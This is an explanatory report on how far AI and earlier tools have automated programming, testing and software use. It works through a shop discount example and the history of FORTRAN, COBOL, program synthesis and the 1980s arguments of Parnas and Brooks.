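# Whether AI will automate programming, software testing and the use of software, and how expectations have changed since the 1950s

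## What it means to automate programming, testing and the use of software

Software consists of programs, which are sequences of instructions that a computer can execute. Programming, or coding, means writing those instructions. People also have to decide what a program should do, test whether it does it, put it into service and change it when circumstances change. Other people then spend their working days using it. Automating any of this work means having a machine do it in place of a person.

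Since the 1950s, people have predicted that machines would do much of the work of programming, testing and using software, and each time others have replied that some part of it would stay with humans. This report covers how much of the work machines will do and how expectations have changed. Both questions are vague until the work is specified, so it helps to follow one small job from beginning to end.

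### A discount for large orders

A shop wants to reward customers who place large orders. This is a need, but it isn't yet something a computer could execute. Suppose the owner decides to give a 5 percent discount whenever the total purchase is greater than $1,000, which is the first example in the textbook chapter *Testing Calculations with ColumnFixture Tables*. This rule is a specification, a statement of what a program must do. Specifications can be in ordinary language, like this one, or in formal notation: for a total *t*, the discount is 0.05*t* if *t* > 1,000, and 0 otherwise.

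The formal version fixes the arithmetic but leaves business questions open, such as whether the total includes sales tax and delivery, and what happens when a customer buys goods for $1,100, takes the $55 discount and returns a $200 item the next day. The rule also makes an order of $1,010 cheaper than one of $1,000, because the discount reduces its price to $959.50. The owner may like this because it tempts people to add something to the basket, or perhaps nobody noticed. Coding skill can't settle these questions, so a person or a system has to ask the owner.

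Design comes next. The shop may have a till program, a website and an invoicing program, and the discount rule could go in each of them or in one place that all three use. A programmer could write the $1,000 threshold into the code or put it on a settings page, where the manager could change it next year in a minute without any programming.

Only now does anyone write code. Source code is the text of a program in a programming language, and for this rule one line is enough:

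`if total >= 1000 then discount = total * 0.05 else discount = 0`

A compiler is a program that translates source code into the machine instructions that the processor executes. It would translate this line without reporting an error, even though the line is wrong. The symbol `>=` means "greater than or equal to", but the owner asked for "greater than", so a customer who spends exactly $1,000 gets $50 that the owner didn't mean to give. A version of the textbook example in the language Ruby, RubyDoc.info's *Eg::Book::MoneyDiscount*, has the same mismatch between the rule in its description and the comparison in its code.

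Testing is how the shop would find out. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. The chapter sets its tests out as a table of eight orders, of which these are four:

| Order total | Correct discount | Discount the program computes |
|---|---|---|
| $999 | $0 | $0 |
| $1,000 | $0 | $50 |
| $1,010 | $50.50 | $50.50 |
| $2,000 | $100 | $100 |

Seven of the eight orders pass and the order for exactly $1,000 fails. A machine can run such a table thousands of times a day, but thinking to include the $1,000 row, and knowing that the correct discount there is zero, requires knowing what the owner wants. Whatever decides whether an output is correct is called a test oracle. A failed test also doesn't show where the mistake is. In the chapter's second example, a company grants credit to customers who have traded with it for more than 12 months, and a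 test for a customer at exactly 12 months fails. The program could be correct, and the fault could be in the test or in how someone stated the rule.

Once the programmer has corrected the comparison, she submits a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before it joins the shared code. Someone then releases the new version to the tills and watches for problems. Maintenance continues for as long as the shop uses the program. The question about returned goods comes up in the first week. Later the tax rules change, or a new model of till needs a new version of everything.

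A clerk at the counter operates the program through its user interface (its screens, fields and buttons) and doesn't need to know that source code exists. She types in the order and reads out the total. When a regular customer complains that his $1,000 order earned him nothing, she gets the manager.

### Programming, software engineering and the use of software

Writing the line of code took a few minutes. That work and everything else in the story before the clerk appears are part of software engineering, the whole work of producing software. In *Software Engineering at Google with Titus Winters*, Winters distinguishes programming from software engineering by time: programming produces code, and software engineering maintains it for as long as it is useful. Google's *What Is Software Engineering?* adds scale and trade-offs to time. All three appear on a small scale in the shop: the rule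 will change next year, three programs must apply it consistently, and a settings page takes more work now but saves work later.

Coding is one of 20 tasks on the list that Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) used to survey professional developers in *You Shall Not Pass!*, though it may take up more than a twentieth of their time. The other tasks include requirements, system design, code review, security, monitoring, documentation and talking to the people who want the software. *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work* (2026) concludes from the older literature that automating the production of code does not in itself automate software engineering, because the hardest problems are ones of understanding, coordination and judgment. The claim that automating code production does not automate software engineering is almost true by definition. The difficulty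 of the other problems implies that automating them would be further work, but not that a machine could never do them.

Testing is one of the tasks in software engineering, and the phrase "automated testing" is often confusing. It usually means that a machine runs the tests, though a person may still have written every test case and its expected result.

The clerk's job lies outside software engineering. Automating it requires a different kind of system, now called a computer-use agent, that can operate programs made for people through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Such an agent could enter orders without access to the shop's source code, and a model could write all the shop's software while the clerk still entered the orders. The word "operations" blurs this distinction because software engineers use it to mean keeping programs running on servers. Choudhuri and colleagues include that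 in their list of software work, but not entering orders.

### Four claims that people confuse

A sentence such as "AI will automate programming" can stand for at least four claims:

- A machine can do a given task, for example write the discount rule correctly.
- Machines do most of the tasks in practice.
- A software project needs no human.
- Fewer people have jobs making software.

Invented numbers help distinguish these claims. Suppose a software firm maintains the programs of this shop and several hundred others. A change like the discount takes its staff 20 hours, including 5 for coding, and the firm delivers 1,000 changes a year. That is 20,000 hours of work a year, or roughly ten full-time jobs. Now suppose a model can write the code for any such change instantly and without mistakes. The claim about what a machine can do is then true for coding.

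Machines may still not do the coding in practice. The firm may distrust the model, or a client's contract may forbid sending source code to another company. Choudhuri and colleagues distinguish whether AI can do a task from whether it should, and a firm can answer the two questions differently. If this firm gets over its doubts and uses the model for every change, its staff still talk to the shop owner, decide how to handle returned goods, review the change and release it. Every project still involves people, but each change takes 15 hours instead of 20.

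Employment also depends on how many changes customers order, because the total hours of work are the number of changes multiplied by the hours per change. At 1,000 changes a year the firm now needs 15,000 hours, and two or three of the ten jobs are surplus. But changes have become cheaper, and shops that used to put up with a clumsy program may start asking for improvements. If orders rise by a third, all ten people are as busy as before, and if orders double, the firm has to hire. So a machine can do all the coding perfectly without any fall in the number of people employed. With flat demand and better tools, the firm could also cut half its staff and still have a person in charge of every change.

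Chen and Stratton (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* that production combines tasks that complement one another, so a gain on one task need not carry over fully to a firm's output or employment.

People still confuse automating the writing of code with replacing programmers. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* quotes him as saying that September that "people thought it was falsified because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers." Whether or not the forecast was accurate, keeping the engineers didn't falsify it, because it was about who would write the code rather than how many engineers would have jobs. In the original interview, he had said that programmers would still need to specify what they wanted and make the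 overall design decisions.

### Partial and near-complete automation

Between a person who types every line and a machine that runs the whole business of software there are many arrangements. Choudhuri and colleagues adapt a five-level scale from earlier research on automation, ordered by who decides and who acts. Applied to the discount, it looks like this:

| Level | Division of work | The discount |
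|---|---|---|
| 1. None | The person decides and acts | A programmer writes the line |
| 2. Decision support | The machine suggests | A model points out that `>=` should be `>`; the programmer makes the change |
| 3. Consensual | The machine acts, and a person must sign off | A model writes the change and its tests; nothing takes effect before approval |
| 4. Monitored | The machine decides and acts, and a person may veto | A model releases the change unless somebody stops it |
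| 5. Full automation | The machine decides and acts alone | The change reaches the tills with minimal human involvement |

Other authors divide the range differently. *Agentic Software Engineering*, a 2025 research roadmap, borrows the levels used for self-driving cars, in which "partial automation" means the car controls steering and speed while the driver supervises constantly and remains responsible. For testing, Schieferdecker's *Navigating the growing field of research on AI for software testing* (2025) uses a scale that runs from no AI support, through assistance with options and selections, to partial and then full automation.

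A level on any of these scales describes one task, and a project has many. Coding the discount might be at level 4 while the conversation with the owner is still at level 1. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) grades a tool's autonomy together with the scope of the change, from a single function to a whole project, and the complexity of the reasoning required. The discount rule is about as easy as software gets on both counts, so a machine that handles it unaided might be of little use for moving a bank's old programs to a new language.

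Partial automation ranges from a tool that completes a line of code to a system that does nearly all the coding and testing under supervision. In all these cases, each product still takes a substantial amount of human labour. Near-complete automation means that machines do almost all the software work, from a stated need to a maintained product, with little human labour per product. At the software firm, the 20 hours per change would fall to perhaps half an hour, most of it spent hearing what the owner wants.

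*A Viable Paradigm of Software Automation* (2025) proposes a system of roughly this kind, called AutoSW. Users need no professional knowledge of software. They describe what they need and supply the physical constraints of the real world, and the system asks questions until the requirements are clear, then plans, implements and delivers the software. Gu and colleagues describe a somewhat different goal, in which routine development is automatic and people concentrate on what to build and on difficult trade-offs. In AutoSW the shop owner is the only person still involved, whereas deciding on difficult trade-offs could occupy many engineers. Whether that still counts as near-complete automation depends on how many hours those decisions take.

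### The share of code written by AI

To show how far they have automated programming, companies most often quote the share of their code that AI writes. Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026) reports that 75% of the company's new code is "AI-generated and approved by engineers", but doesn't define how this is counted. The method of counting can change the figure greatly. An earlier formula, in Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google*, divides the number of characters that programmers accept from AI suggestions by the total they either accept or type by hand, leaving out copied and pasted text. A programmer who pastes 900 characters from an older program, types 50 and accepts 50 from the tool would score 50%, although the tool supplied only 5% of the text.

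The share of code written by AI depends just as much on what counts as code. In late 2025 Redwood Research estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines that went into shared code at Anthropic, and probably closer to 90% of all useful code, including scripts run only once. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes the same distinction for May 2026, reporting more than 80% for shared code and a leadership estimate of 90% or more for all useful code.

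Even an exact count of the share of code written by AI would measure text rather than work saved. A programmer could dictate the discount rule to a model symbol by symbol and reach 100% without saving any effort. Compilers already produce practically all the machine instructions that computers execute, and nobody concludes from this that programming is over. The share also rises when AI writes code that nobody would otherwise have written, which doesn't reduce anyone's existing work.

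The volume of code is also a misleading measure of productivity. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR, uses a standard economic formula to estimate what an eightfold increase would mean for a researcher's total output. If coding took a fraction β of working time before AI, and code output grows by a factor *M* while all other work stays the same, total output grows by a factor of *M* to the power β. With β at one half and *M* at 8, total output grows by a factor of about 2.8. This assumes that each new line is worth as much as an old one. Kwa says the true figure could be lower, partly because the added code may be wordier or barely useful.

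Counting the hours people spend finishing and maintaining each change would measure automation more directly. At the imaginary software firm, the model writes all the code, but people still spend 15 of the original 20 hours on each change.

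## Compilers and the first claims that programmers would not be needed, 1950–1985

Compilers now produce practically all machine instructions, but in the early 1950s people wrote nearly all of them by hand. To add tax to a price, a programmer told the computer to fetch the number in one memory cell, add the number in another and store the result in a third. She wrote each operation and each cell as a number. If she inserted an instruction near the beginning, everything after it moved to different cells, and she had to correct the numbers that referred to those cells.

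"Automatic programming" was the name for almost anything that relieved her of this. John Backus led the FORTRAN project at IBM, which built the first compiler that many programmers trusted. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus (1981) recalls that in 1954 many of his colleagues used the phrase to mean only symbolic addresses: the programmer wrote `ADD TAX`, and a program filled in the numbers. To others it meant a library of subroutines, ready-made pieces of program for jobs such as taking a square root, which the system copied in and connected to the right memory cells. The most popular systems were interpreters, which made the machine behave like an imaginary computer with handier instructions and translated each of these into real ones while the program ran.

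The early systems were convenient, but they slowed the machine down by a factor of five or ten. That experience and their own struggles with loops and addresses had convinced programmers that nobody could automate efficient programming. They also distrusted the publicity. Backus writes that enthusiasts credited their systems with "almost human abilities" to understand what a user needed, although the systems did clerical work slowly and were full of exceptions.

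### What IBM promised in 1954

Backus proposed FORTRAN, short for "formula translating system", in late 1953, largely because programming was expensive. A computing centre spent at least as much on programmers as on the computer, and debugging took a quarter to a half of the computer's time. If a centre spent the same on each and debugging took half the computer's time, programming and debugging made up three quarters of its running costs, which was Backus's upper estimate. That share would rise as computers got cheaper.

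In a preliminary report that November, IBM (1954) made a promise that people have repeated ever since, that FORTRAN "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging". The promise was narrower than it may seem. The report used "coding" to mean writing out the instructions and grouped "programming" with analysis, the work of deciding how to solve the problem, which people would still have to do. Of every dollar spent on an average problem, the report attributed less than 25 cents to analysis and programming, more than 25 cents to people coding and debugging, and about 25 cents each to machine time for debugging and for the final run. Eliminating coding and debugging would therefore cut the cost of a problem by more than half.

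Even this narrower promise was wrong about debugging. Backus later called his group "hopelessly optimistic" about this, and the first version of FORTRAN was weak at detecting mistakes in users' programs. The group also underestimated how long its own work would take. In late 1954 it told customers that the compiler would be ready in about six months, and its estimate remained six months until it finished in April 1957.

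The report also promised that a FORTRAN program would run about as fast as one coded by hand. Customers who heard the group's talks disbelieved this claim more than any other.

### Why inefficiency had nowhere to hide

IBM was building FORTRAN for its next large computer, the 704, which made the promise harder to keep. Scientific programs work mostly with floating-point numbers, which the machine stores as digits and an exponent, as in 1.5 × 10⁶. Earlier computers, unlike the 704, had no instructions for floating-point arithmetic, so programs relied on slow subroutines that took up most of the running time. Many also lacked index registers, small stores that adjust the address in an instruction so that the same instruction can work through a list. On those machines, an automatic system could handle loops and addresses inefficiently because the added delay was small compared with the time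 spent on floating-point arithmetic.

The 704 had both features built in, and its floating-point arithmetic was about ten times faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program on an older machine spends 90 seconds on floating-point arithmetic and 5 seconds tracking loops and addresses, and that an automatic system triples the latter to 15 seconds. The program then takes 105 seconds instead of 95, which many people would accept. If the arithmetic takes only 9 seconds, the program takes 24 seconds instead of 14, which is about 70% slower, and a hand coder could widen the gap by using the new index registers.

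Backus's group believed that customers might reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-coded ones. The group therefore treated language design as the easy part and put most of its effort, 18 person-years in all, into the translator.

### How the compiler handled a formula and a loop

Backus, Beeber and colleagues, in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (1957), give the example of a statement that finds one solution of the quadratic equation A*x*² + B*x* + C = 0:

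`ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A`

Here `*` means multiplication, `**` means "to the power of" and `SQRTF` is the square root. The 704 could do only one operation at a time, so the compiler first had to establish an order. It scanned the formula once and gave each operation a level number, based on the parentheses and on the usual rule that powers come before multiplication and multiplication before addition. It then split the formula into small steps, each with an intermediate result. Somewhat simplified, they look like this:

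1. `t1 = B/2.0`
2. `t2 = t1*t1`
3. `t3 = t2 - A*C`
4. `t4 =` the square root of `t3`
5. `ROOT = (t4 - t1)/A`

The formula contains `B/2.0` twice, but the compiled program calculates it once. It also squares the result with a single multiplication instead of calling the slower general routine for powers. When one step leaves its result in the register that the next step uses, the compiler omits the instructions to store that result and fetch it back.

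Loops were harder. The statement `DO 10 J = 1, 20` repeats everything down to the statement numbered 10 as J goes from 1 to 20. Suppose the loop uses `A(3,J)`, the entry in row 3 and column J of a table with 20 rows. Computer memory is one long line of cells, and FORTRAN stored tables in it column by column, so the entry in row I and column J is (I − 1) + 20 × (J − 1) cells after the first. `A(3,7)` is 122 cells along and `A(3,8)` is 142. A simple compiler would produce instructions that repeat this whole calculation, including the multiplication, on every pass through the loop. A good programmer would see that the position moves by 20 each time and add 20 instead.

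The FORTRAN compiler found this shortcut too, if a DO statement controlled the changing subscript (the J in the parentheses). It also moved calculations out of a loop when they didn't need repeating. The number of cases to analyse grew exponentially with the number of subscripts, which was a main reason the group allowed no more than three.

The 704 had only three index registers to hold such positions, and a large program could need many more. The compiler first produced a program for an imaginary 704 with as many index registers as the program needed. It then simulated the program's path, choosing at random wherever the path branched, to estimate how often each stretch would run. It assigned the three real registers first to the stretches it expected to run most often, so that most of the extra saving and reloading happened in parts that seldom ran. Backus writes that the results often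 astonished the group, because the compiler rearranged programs in ways that they, as programmers, wouldn't have thought of.

### How much work FORTRAN saved

Backus and colleagues reported in 1957 that coding in FORTRAN took between a quarter and a twentieth of the time it took in assembly language. The compiled programs were not appreciably longer than hand-coded ones. In the one job they describe in detail, a programmer took a one-day course and wrote 47 statements in four hours, and the compiler turned these into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. He estimated that coding by hand might have taken three days and wouldn't have made the program appreciably faster. The group chose this example itself and warned that such examples are seldom a good measure.

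Customers' behaviour is better evidence, since they had been sceptical and computer time was expensive. A survey of 26 computing centres with a 704 in April 1958, a year after the compiler's release, found that more than half used FORTRAN for most of their problems. By that autumn FORTRAN was producing more than half of the machine instructions for the 66 or so machines in use. AI companies now report the share of code that AI writes. By the same measure, the compiler was already writing most of the code for these machines in 1958.

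People still chose the method of calculation, wrote it down in FORTRAN and looked for their own mistakes. The programmer with the 47 statements got wrong results on his first run and had to find the faulty statement. But programmers were no longer the only people doing this work. Backus's group had wanted engineers and scientists to write their own programs, and by 1957 some of them were learning to do so in courses of one to three days.

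### Simon's prediction

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, expected automation to go much further. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who disagrees with him, quotes a passage from the 1960s in which Simon thought programming "far more likely" to die out as an occupation than to gain unlimited power. This compares two outcomes that could both be unlikely, but the next sentence is a plainer forecast: "More and more, computers will program themselves." *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026) quotes his 1965 statement that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do".

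Simon was more careful in a 1960 essay on what the business corporation would look like in 1985. Langlois (2002) shows in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* that Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in flexible, general-purpose problem solving and in using their senses, hands and legs. Langlois thinks the essay held up remarkably well.

The twenty years ended in 1985. Simon (1986), in *Whether Software Engineering Needs to be Artificially Intelligent*, wrote that compilers don't solve the problem of turning an unstructured situation into a structured problem. In the shop example from the previous section, this is the step from a customer with a returned $200 item to a rule about discounts on returned goods. Simon hadn't given up on automating that step, and he thought that software engineers would have to work with artificial intelligence researchers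 or reinvent their field.

### Programs that managers could read

FORTRAN was for people who knew mathematics. COBOL, which a committee of computer makers and users designed in 1959 and 1960 with the backing of the US Department of Defense, was for business, and its designers made it look like English. The shop's discount rule could read:

`IF ORDER-TOTAL IS GREATER THAN 1000 MULTIPLY ORDER-TOTAL BY 0.05 GIVING DISCOUNT ELSE MOVE ZERO TO DISCOUNT.`

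The hope behind this style, according to *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"*, was that a manager could read such a program and perhaps even write one, and that programmers would lose their monopoly. According to a 2013 review in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine of a history of programmers, some people saw the new languages as a way to replace programmers with cheaper labour, while others wanted them to help skilled programmers finish large systems on time. The reviewer calls these expectations inconsistent and says the languages fell short of them.

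The hope was reasonable, since a shop owner who would never notice the difference between `>` and `>=` might well notice "greater than or equal to". But the line doesn't tell her whether ORDER-TOTAL includes sales tax, which depends on another part of the program. The program also has to describe every file, the exact layout of every record and the order in which everything happens. Like FORTRAN, COBOL automated the translation into machine instructions, but for payrolls and invoices. Its sentences were easier to read, but a long program still wasn't easy to understand, and the people who wrote COBOL for a living were programmers.

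### Application development without programmers

By the late 1970s many companies had a backlog of programs that their staff wanted and nobody had time to write. In *Application Development Without Programmers*, published in the early 1980s, the computing consultant and author James Martin argued that the number of computers was growing much faster than the number of programmers, so most computers would have to be put to work at least partly without programmers. His solution was for office staff to build the programs they needed themselves, using tools that let them describe the results they wanted instead of the steps to produce them.

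Such tools became known as fourth-generation languages, after machine code, assembly language, and languages like FORTRAN and COBOL. SQL, a language for databases that IBM researchers designed in the 1970s, is the best-known survivor. To find out how much each customer has spent, the shop's manager could write:

`SELECT customer, SUM(total) FROM orders GROUP BY customer`

A COBOL programmer would have had to write code to read the file, sort it, add up the amounts and detect where one customer's orders ended and the next one's began. With SQL, the database system works out these steps. This removed the need for a programmer for reports and simple queries, though spreadsheets soon reached far more office workers. Someone still had to design the table of orders and make decisions such as whether returned orders stayed in it. A manager who didn't know what had been decided could get the wrong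 totals. Professionals usually still wrote the programs that took orders at the till, where several clerks might change the same record at once.

Other products tried to let people create programs without using a programming language. The Last One, a 1981 British program for small computers, asked its user questions through menus and generated a program in BASIC, a simple language. Its name came from the idea that nobody would need to buy another program. It wrote routine code for storing and retrieving records, but users had to know already which records they wanted and what should happen to them.

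Computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools were aimed at professionals and at the stage before coding. An analyst drew on-screen diagrams of a company's data and how it moved between departments. The tool kept the definitions in one place and reported inconsistencies, such as a report that used a figure nobody had entered. Some tools also generated COBOL and database definitions from the diagrams. The tools could detect that two diagrams contradicted each other, but an analyst still had to find out whether either of them was what the company wanted. When programmers corrected the generated code by hand, someone also had to correct the diagrams, or they no longer matched the code.

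David Parnas, a software engineer, said in 1985 that "automatic programming" had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than the programmer already had.

### More programmers than before

Programming was barely an occupation in the early 1950s. Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, recalls in *The Humble Programmer*, his 1972 Turing Award lecture, that after three years of programming he had to choose between it and theoretical physics, and wondered what he would become if he chose programming. By 1958 the occupation was established enough for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics to include a special report on programmers in *Automation and employment opportunities for officeworkers* (Paschell and Willis, 1958), a bulletin about how computers would affect clerical jobs.

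In 1967, ten years after the release of FORTRAN, at least 100,000 people in the United States worked as programmers, and industry observers saw an immediate need for 50,000 more. According to Fortune magazine, programming had probably become the country's best-paid technological occupation. The US government's household survey for 1983 counted 443,000 programmers and another 276,000 systems analysts and computer scientists. The two counts of programmers may use slightly different definitions, but that could hardly explain a fourfold difference.

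These numbers don't prove that compilers created the jobs, because computers were also becoming cheaper, more powerful and far more common. Dijkstra says that people had expected more powerful machines to end the difficulty of programming. Instead, the machines let people attempt much larger programs, and a "software crisis" followed. In *Software as Labor Process*, Ensmenger and Aspray trace complaints about late, costly and unreliable software, and about the shortage of programmers, back almost to the first software. By the early 1980s most programmers used a compiler to translate their code into machine instructions, and employers were still looking for more programmers.

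## Programs derived from specifications, and the 1980s case against full automation

FORTRAN and COBOL compilers translated methods that people had already worked out. From the late 1960s, some researchers in artificial intelligence wanted the computer to find the method too. A person would state in formal logic what the result had to be, and the machine would construct a program that produced it. This is called program synthesis. In its deductive form, the machine derives the program from a mathematical proof.

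*Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (Green, 1969) described how QA3, a theorem prover at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), could write simple programs. A theorem prover searches for a chain of logical steps from axioms to a conjecture. Green expressed a specification as a relation R(*x*, *y*), which is true when *y* is a correct output for the input *x*. He then had QA3 try to prove that for every *x* there is a *y* for which R(*x*, *y*) is true.

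A proof can establish that something exists without producing it. In a crowd of 400, for example, at least two people must share a birthday, but the proof of this doesn't identify them. Green needed a constructive proof, which shows how to find *y* for any given *x*, because the instructions for finding *y* are the program.

### The larger of two numbers

Suppose the program should take two numbers, *a* and *b*, and return the larger. The specification has to say what "the larger" means, and three conditions on the output *z* are enough:

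- *z* ≥ *a*
- *z* ≥ *b*
- *z* = *a* or *z* = *b*

The theorem is that for all numbers *a* and *b*, some *z* meets all three conditions. To prove it, split the problem into two cases. If *a* ≥ *b*, choose *z* = *a*. The first condition then becomes *a* ≥ *a*, which is always true, the second is what the case assumes, and the third holds because *z* = *a*. If *a* < *b*, choose *z* = *b*, and the conditions hold for similar reasons. There are no other cases, so the proof is finished, and the program consists of the choices it made:

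`if a >= b then a else b`

The case split has become the "if", and the value chosen in each case has become a branch.

A theorem prover like QA3 works less directly, by assuming that no suitable *z* exists and searching for a contradiction. Green attached a marker to this assumption to record the current candidate for *z*, and the marker changed whenever the prover substituted something for *z*. *Program Synthesis in Saturation* (Hozzová, Kovács and colleagues, 2024) still uses this device. In this example, its prover could derive that *a* is a correct answer if *a* ≥ *b*, store that branch, and continue on the assumption that *a* < *b*. It stops once the stored branches cover every case.

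Green wrote that programs made this way have no errors, but this is true only in the sense that they meet the specification. The third condition above is easy to forget. Without it, a program that ignores minus signs and adds the two numbers would also qualify. For 3 and 5 it would return 8, which is at least as large as both, so the program could be proved correct despite being useless.

QA3 solved a problem of about this size, putting two different numbers in ascending order. Sorting a list of any length requires repetition, so the proof needs mathematical induction, which lets the prover assume that the program already works on every smaller input. For the list 3, 1, 2, it can assume that the program sorts 1, 2, so the only remaining step is to put the 3 in its place. In the finished program, this assumption becomes recursion, a step in which the program calls itself.

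### Why the programs stayed small

QA3 at first failed to write the sorting program in a reasonable time, although Green found a correct proof himself. It succeeded after he reformulated the axioms. In the version he describes in detail, he had to define what it means for a number to be on a list, for a list to be in order, and for one list to be a sorted version of another. He also described a ready-made function for merging a number into a sorted list and supplied the induction assumption. QA3 produced a one-line program that merges the list's first number into the sorted remainder unless the list is empty.

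Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger tried to make induction a regular part of the method. *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis* (Manna and Waldinger, 1978) gives the example of a whole-number square root, where the program must find a *z* such that *z*² ≤ *n* < (*z* + 1)². For *n* = 20 the answer is 4, because 20 lies between 16 and 25. The specification doesn't include a method for finding *z*. The system they designed, but had not yet implemented, keeps a table of known facts and goals, with a piece of program next to some of them, and applies rules that add new rows. When a goal reduces to "true", the entry beside it is the finished program. *Synthesis* (Manna and Waldinger, 1979) describes a running system, DEDALUS, which rewrote the specification step by step until it became a program.

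Finding the proof was the main technical obstacle. If a prover could continue in ten ways at each step and the shortest proof took twelve steps, there would be a trillion sequences of that length, nearly all of them useless. Real provers search more selectively, but Green saw the same problem in QA3, which could not distinguish facts about sorting from facts about the programming language and could waste effort on the wrong kind. *Research on Automatic Program-Synthesis Systems*, an undated SRI proposal, calls the results of the early work "understandably meager".

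Better provers and faster computers helped less than one might expect. In 1981, Manna and Waldinger worked out by hand a proof that yields the unification algorithm, which finds substitutions that make two expressions identical. In *Deductive Synthesis of the Unification Algorithm*, Waldinger (2020) still called deriving it automatically a novel research effort. He had to add a condition to the specification before the proof by induction would work, and he didn't know how a machine could discover that condition. Hozzová and colleagues avoid induction by limiting themselves to programs without recursion.

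A faster search also wouldn't make specifications easier to write. The specification for the larger of two numbers contains four comparisons, while the program contains only one. The square root is a better case for the method, because its specification is one line and the program needs a loop. But most business rules are more like the shop's discount, whose formal version is almost the program, so a person who can write it has done most of the coding.

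### Parnas on specifications that nobody can trust

In June 1985 David Parnas resigned from a panel that advised the US Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. In the eight short essays of *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) explained why he thought nobody could build trustworthy software for the plan. One of them contains his remark that automatic programming was a euphemism. The oldest use of the term he knew was in a 1940s paper, where it meant that the programmer wrote a short code and the computer punched the right holes in a paper tape.

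Parnas thought automatic programming would disappoint whichever kind of specification people gave it. If the specification describes a method, writing it is programming. If it describes only the result, the derived program is usually "woefully inefficient". He added that people make mistakes in specifications just as they do in programs.

Parnas's complaint about inefficiency concerned the techniques of 1985, but his point about mistakes applies to any technique. FORTRAN's first customers had also complained that compilers were inefficient, and a better compiler resolved that. In the missile system, the software would have to tell warheads from decoys when nobody knew what either would look like in an attack, so nobody could write a reliable specification. Mathematical proof couldn't fix this. All the proofs of programs that Parnas had seen were for programs of well under 500 lines, and although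 that limit could rise, a proof for a program of any length would show only that it matched a specification that might be wrong.

This is a strong argument against relying on the missile system, but it isn't a reason to prefer human programmers to machines. Parnas said he couldn't build the software himself, even with all the resources he wanted.

### Brooks and the limits of faster coding

In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, turned doubts like these into a general forecast that no single development would by itself improve productivity, reliability or simplicity tenfold within a decade. He divided the difficulties of software into two kinds. Essential difficulties lie in working out what the program should be: its data, its rules and how they fit together. Accidental difficulties lie in expressing this in a programming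 language and getting it to run on a machine. He used "accidental" in Aristotle's sense, to mean not inherent in a thing. In the shop, deciding how to treat returned goods is an essential difficulty, and typing `>=` instead of `>` is an accidental one.

Brooks thought software was hard by nature. Large programs contain few repeated parts, because programmers turn anything they need twice into a subroutine. Programs also have to conform to tax rules, other programs and office habits that follow no common logic. Users keep asking for changes, and no single diagram can show the whole structure. The big improvements of the past had removed accidental difficulties, meaning those not inherent in software. Most observers credited high-level languages such as FORTRAN with at least a fivefold gain in productivity, but Brooks argued that nobody could repeat that gain because the largest accidental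 difficulties had already gone.

His reasoning comes down to a short calculation. Let the whole job take one unit of time, and suppose a tool makes a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast. That share now takes *f*/*s*, and the rest still takes 1 − *f*. The job as a whole therefore speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law, from a similar argument about computers with several processors. For a tenfold gain, the new time, (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*, must be at most one tenth. Since *f*/*s* is always more than zero, 1 − *f* must be less than one tenth, so *f* must be more than nine tenths, however large *s* is.

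| Share of the work that the tool speeds up | Overall gain if that share becomes 10 times as fast | Overall gain if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

The imaginary software firm is in the first row. Coding is a quarter of its work, so even a perfect coding machine would make the firm only 1.3 times as fast.

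The arithmetic is sound, but the forecast also depends on the value of *f*, which Brooks didn't measure. He wrote that he believed conceptual work was now taking most of the time, which was plausible in 1986. By the same formula, a fivefold gain from high-level languages means they had sped up at least four fifths of the earlier work, so accidental difficulties had once been most of the job.

An "essential" difficulty is one that whoever builds the software has to deal with, whether that is a person or a machine. If a machine takes over some of the design, that work moves into *f*, because the formula doesn't distinguish design from typing. The calculation limits what a tool can achieve by helping people express their decisions, but it doesn't limit what a machine can achieve by making good decisions itself.

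Brooks had separate reasons, based on the methods of 1986, for doubting that such a machine was coming. He agreed with Parnas that artificial intelligence had no general body of technique, since the methods for recognising speech had little in common with those for recognising images. He expected more from expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, because they could give inexperienced programmers the advice of the best ones. He knew automatic programming worked for some problems, such as sorting and some differential equations. In these cases, a few numbers describe the problem, many methods of solution are known, and clear rules determine which one to use. Brooks found it "hard even to imagine" how anyone could extend this approach to ordinary software.

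Brooks had two reservations about formal verification, a computer-checked proof that a program meets its specification. The first was that it took so much work that people had verified only a few substantial programs. He expected it to be important for things like secure operating systems, but not to save labour. The second was that even perfect verification shows only that a program meets its specification, and he wrote that arriving at a complete and consistent specification is the hardest part of the task. In his view, clients can't specify a modern program correctly until they have tried some versions of it. Making proofs easier wouldn't change that, but making versions easier to build would help, and Brooks recommended building quick prototypes for clients to try.

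### What programmers know and don't write down

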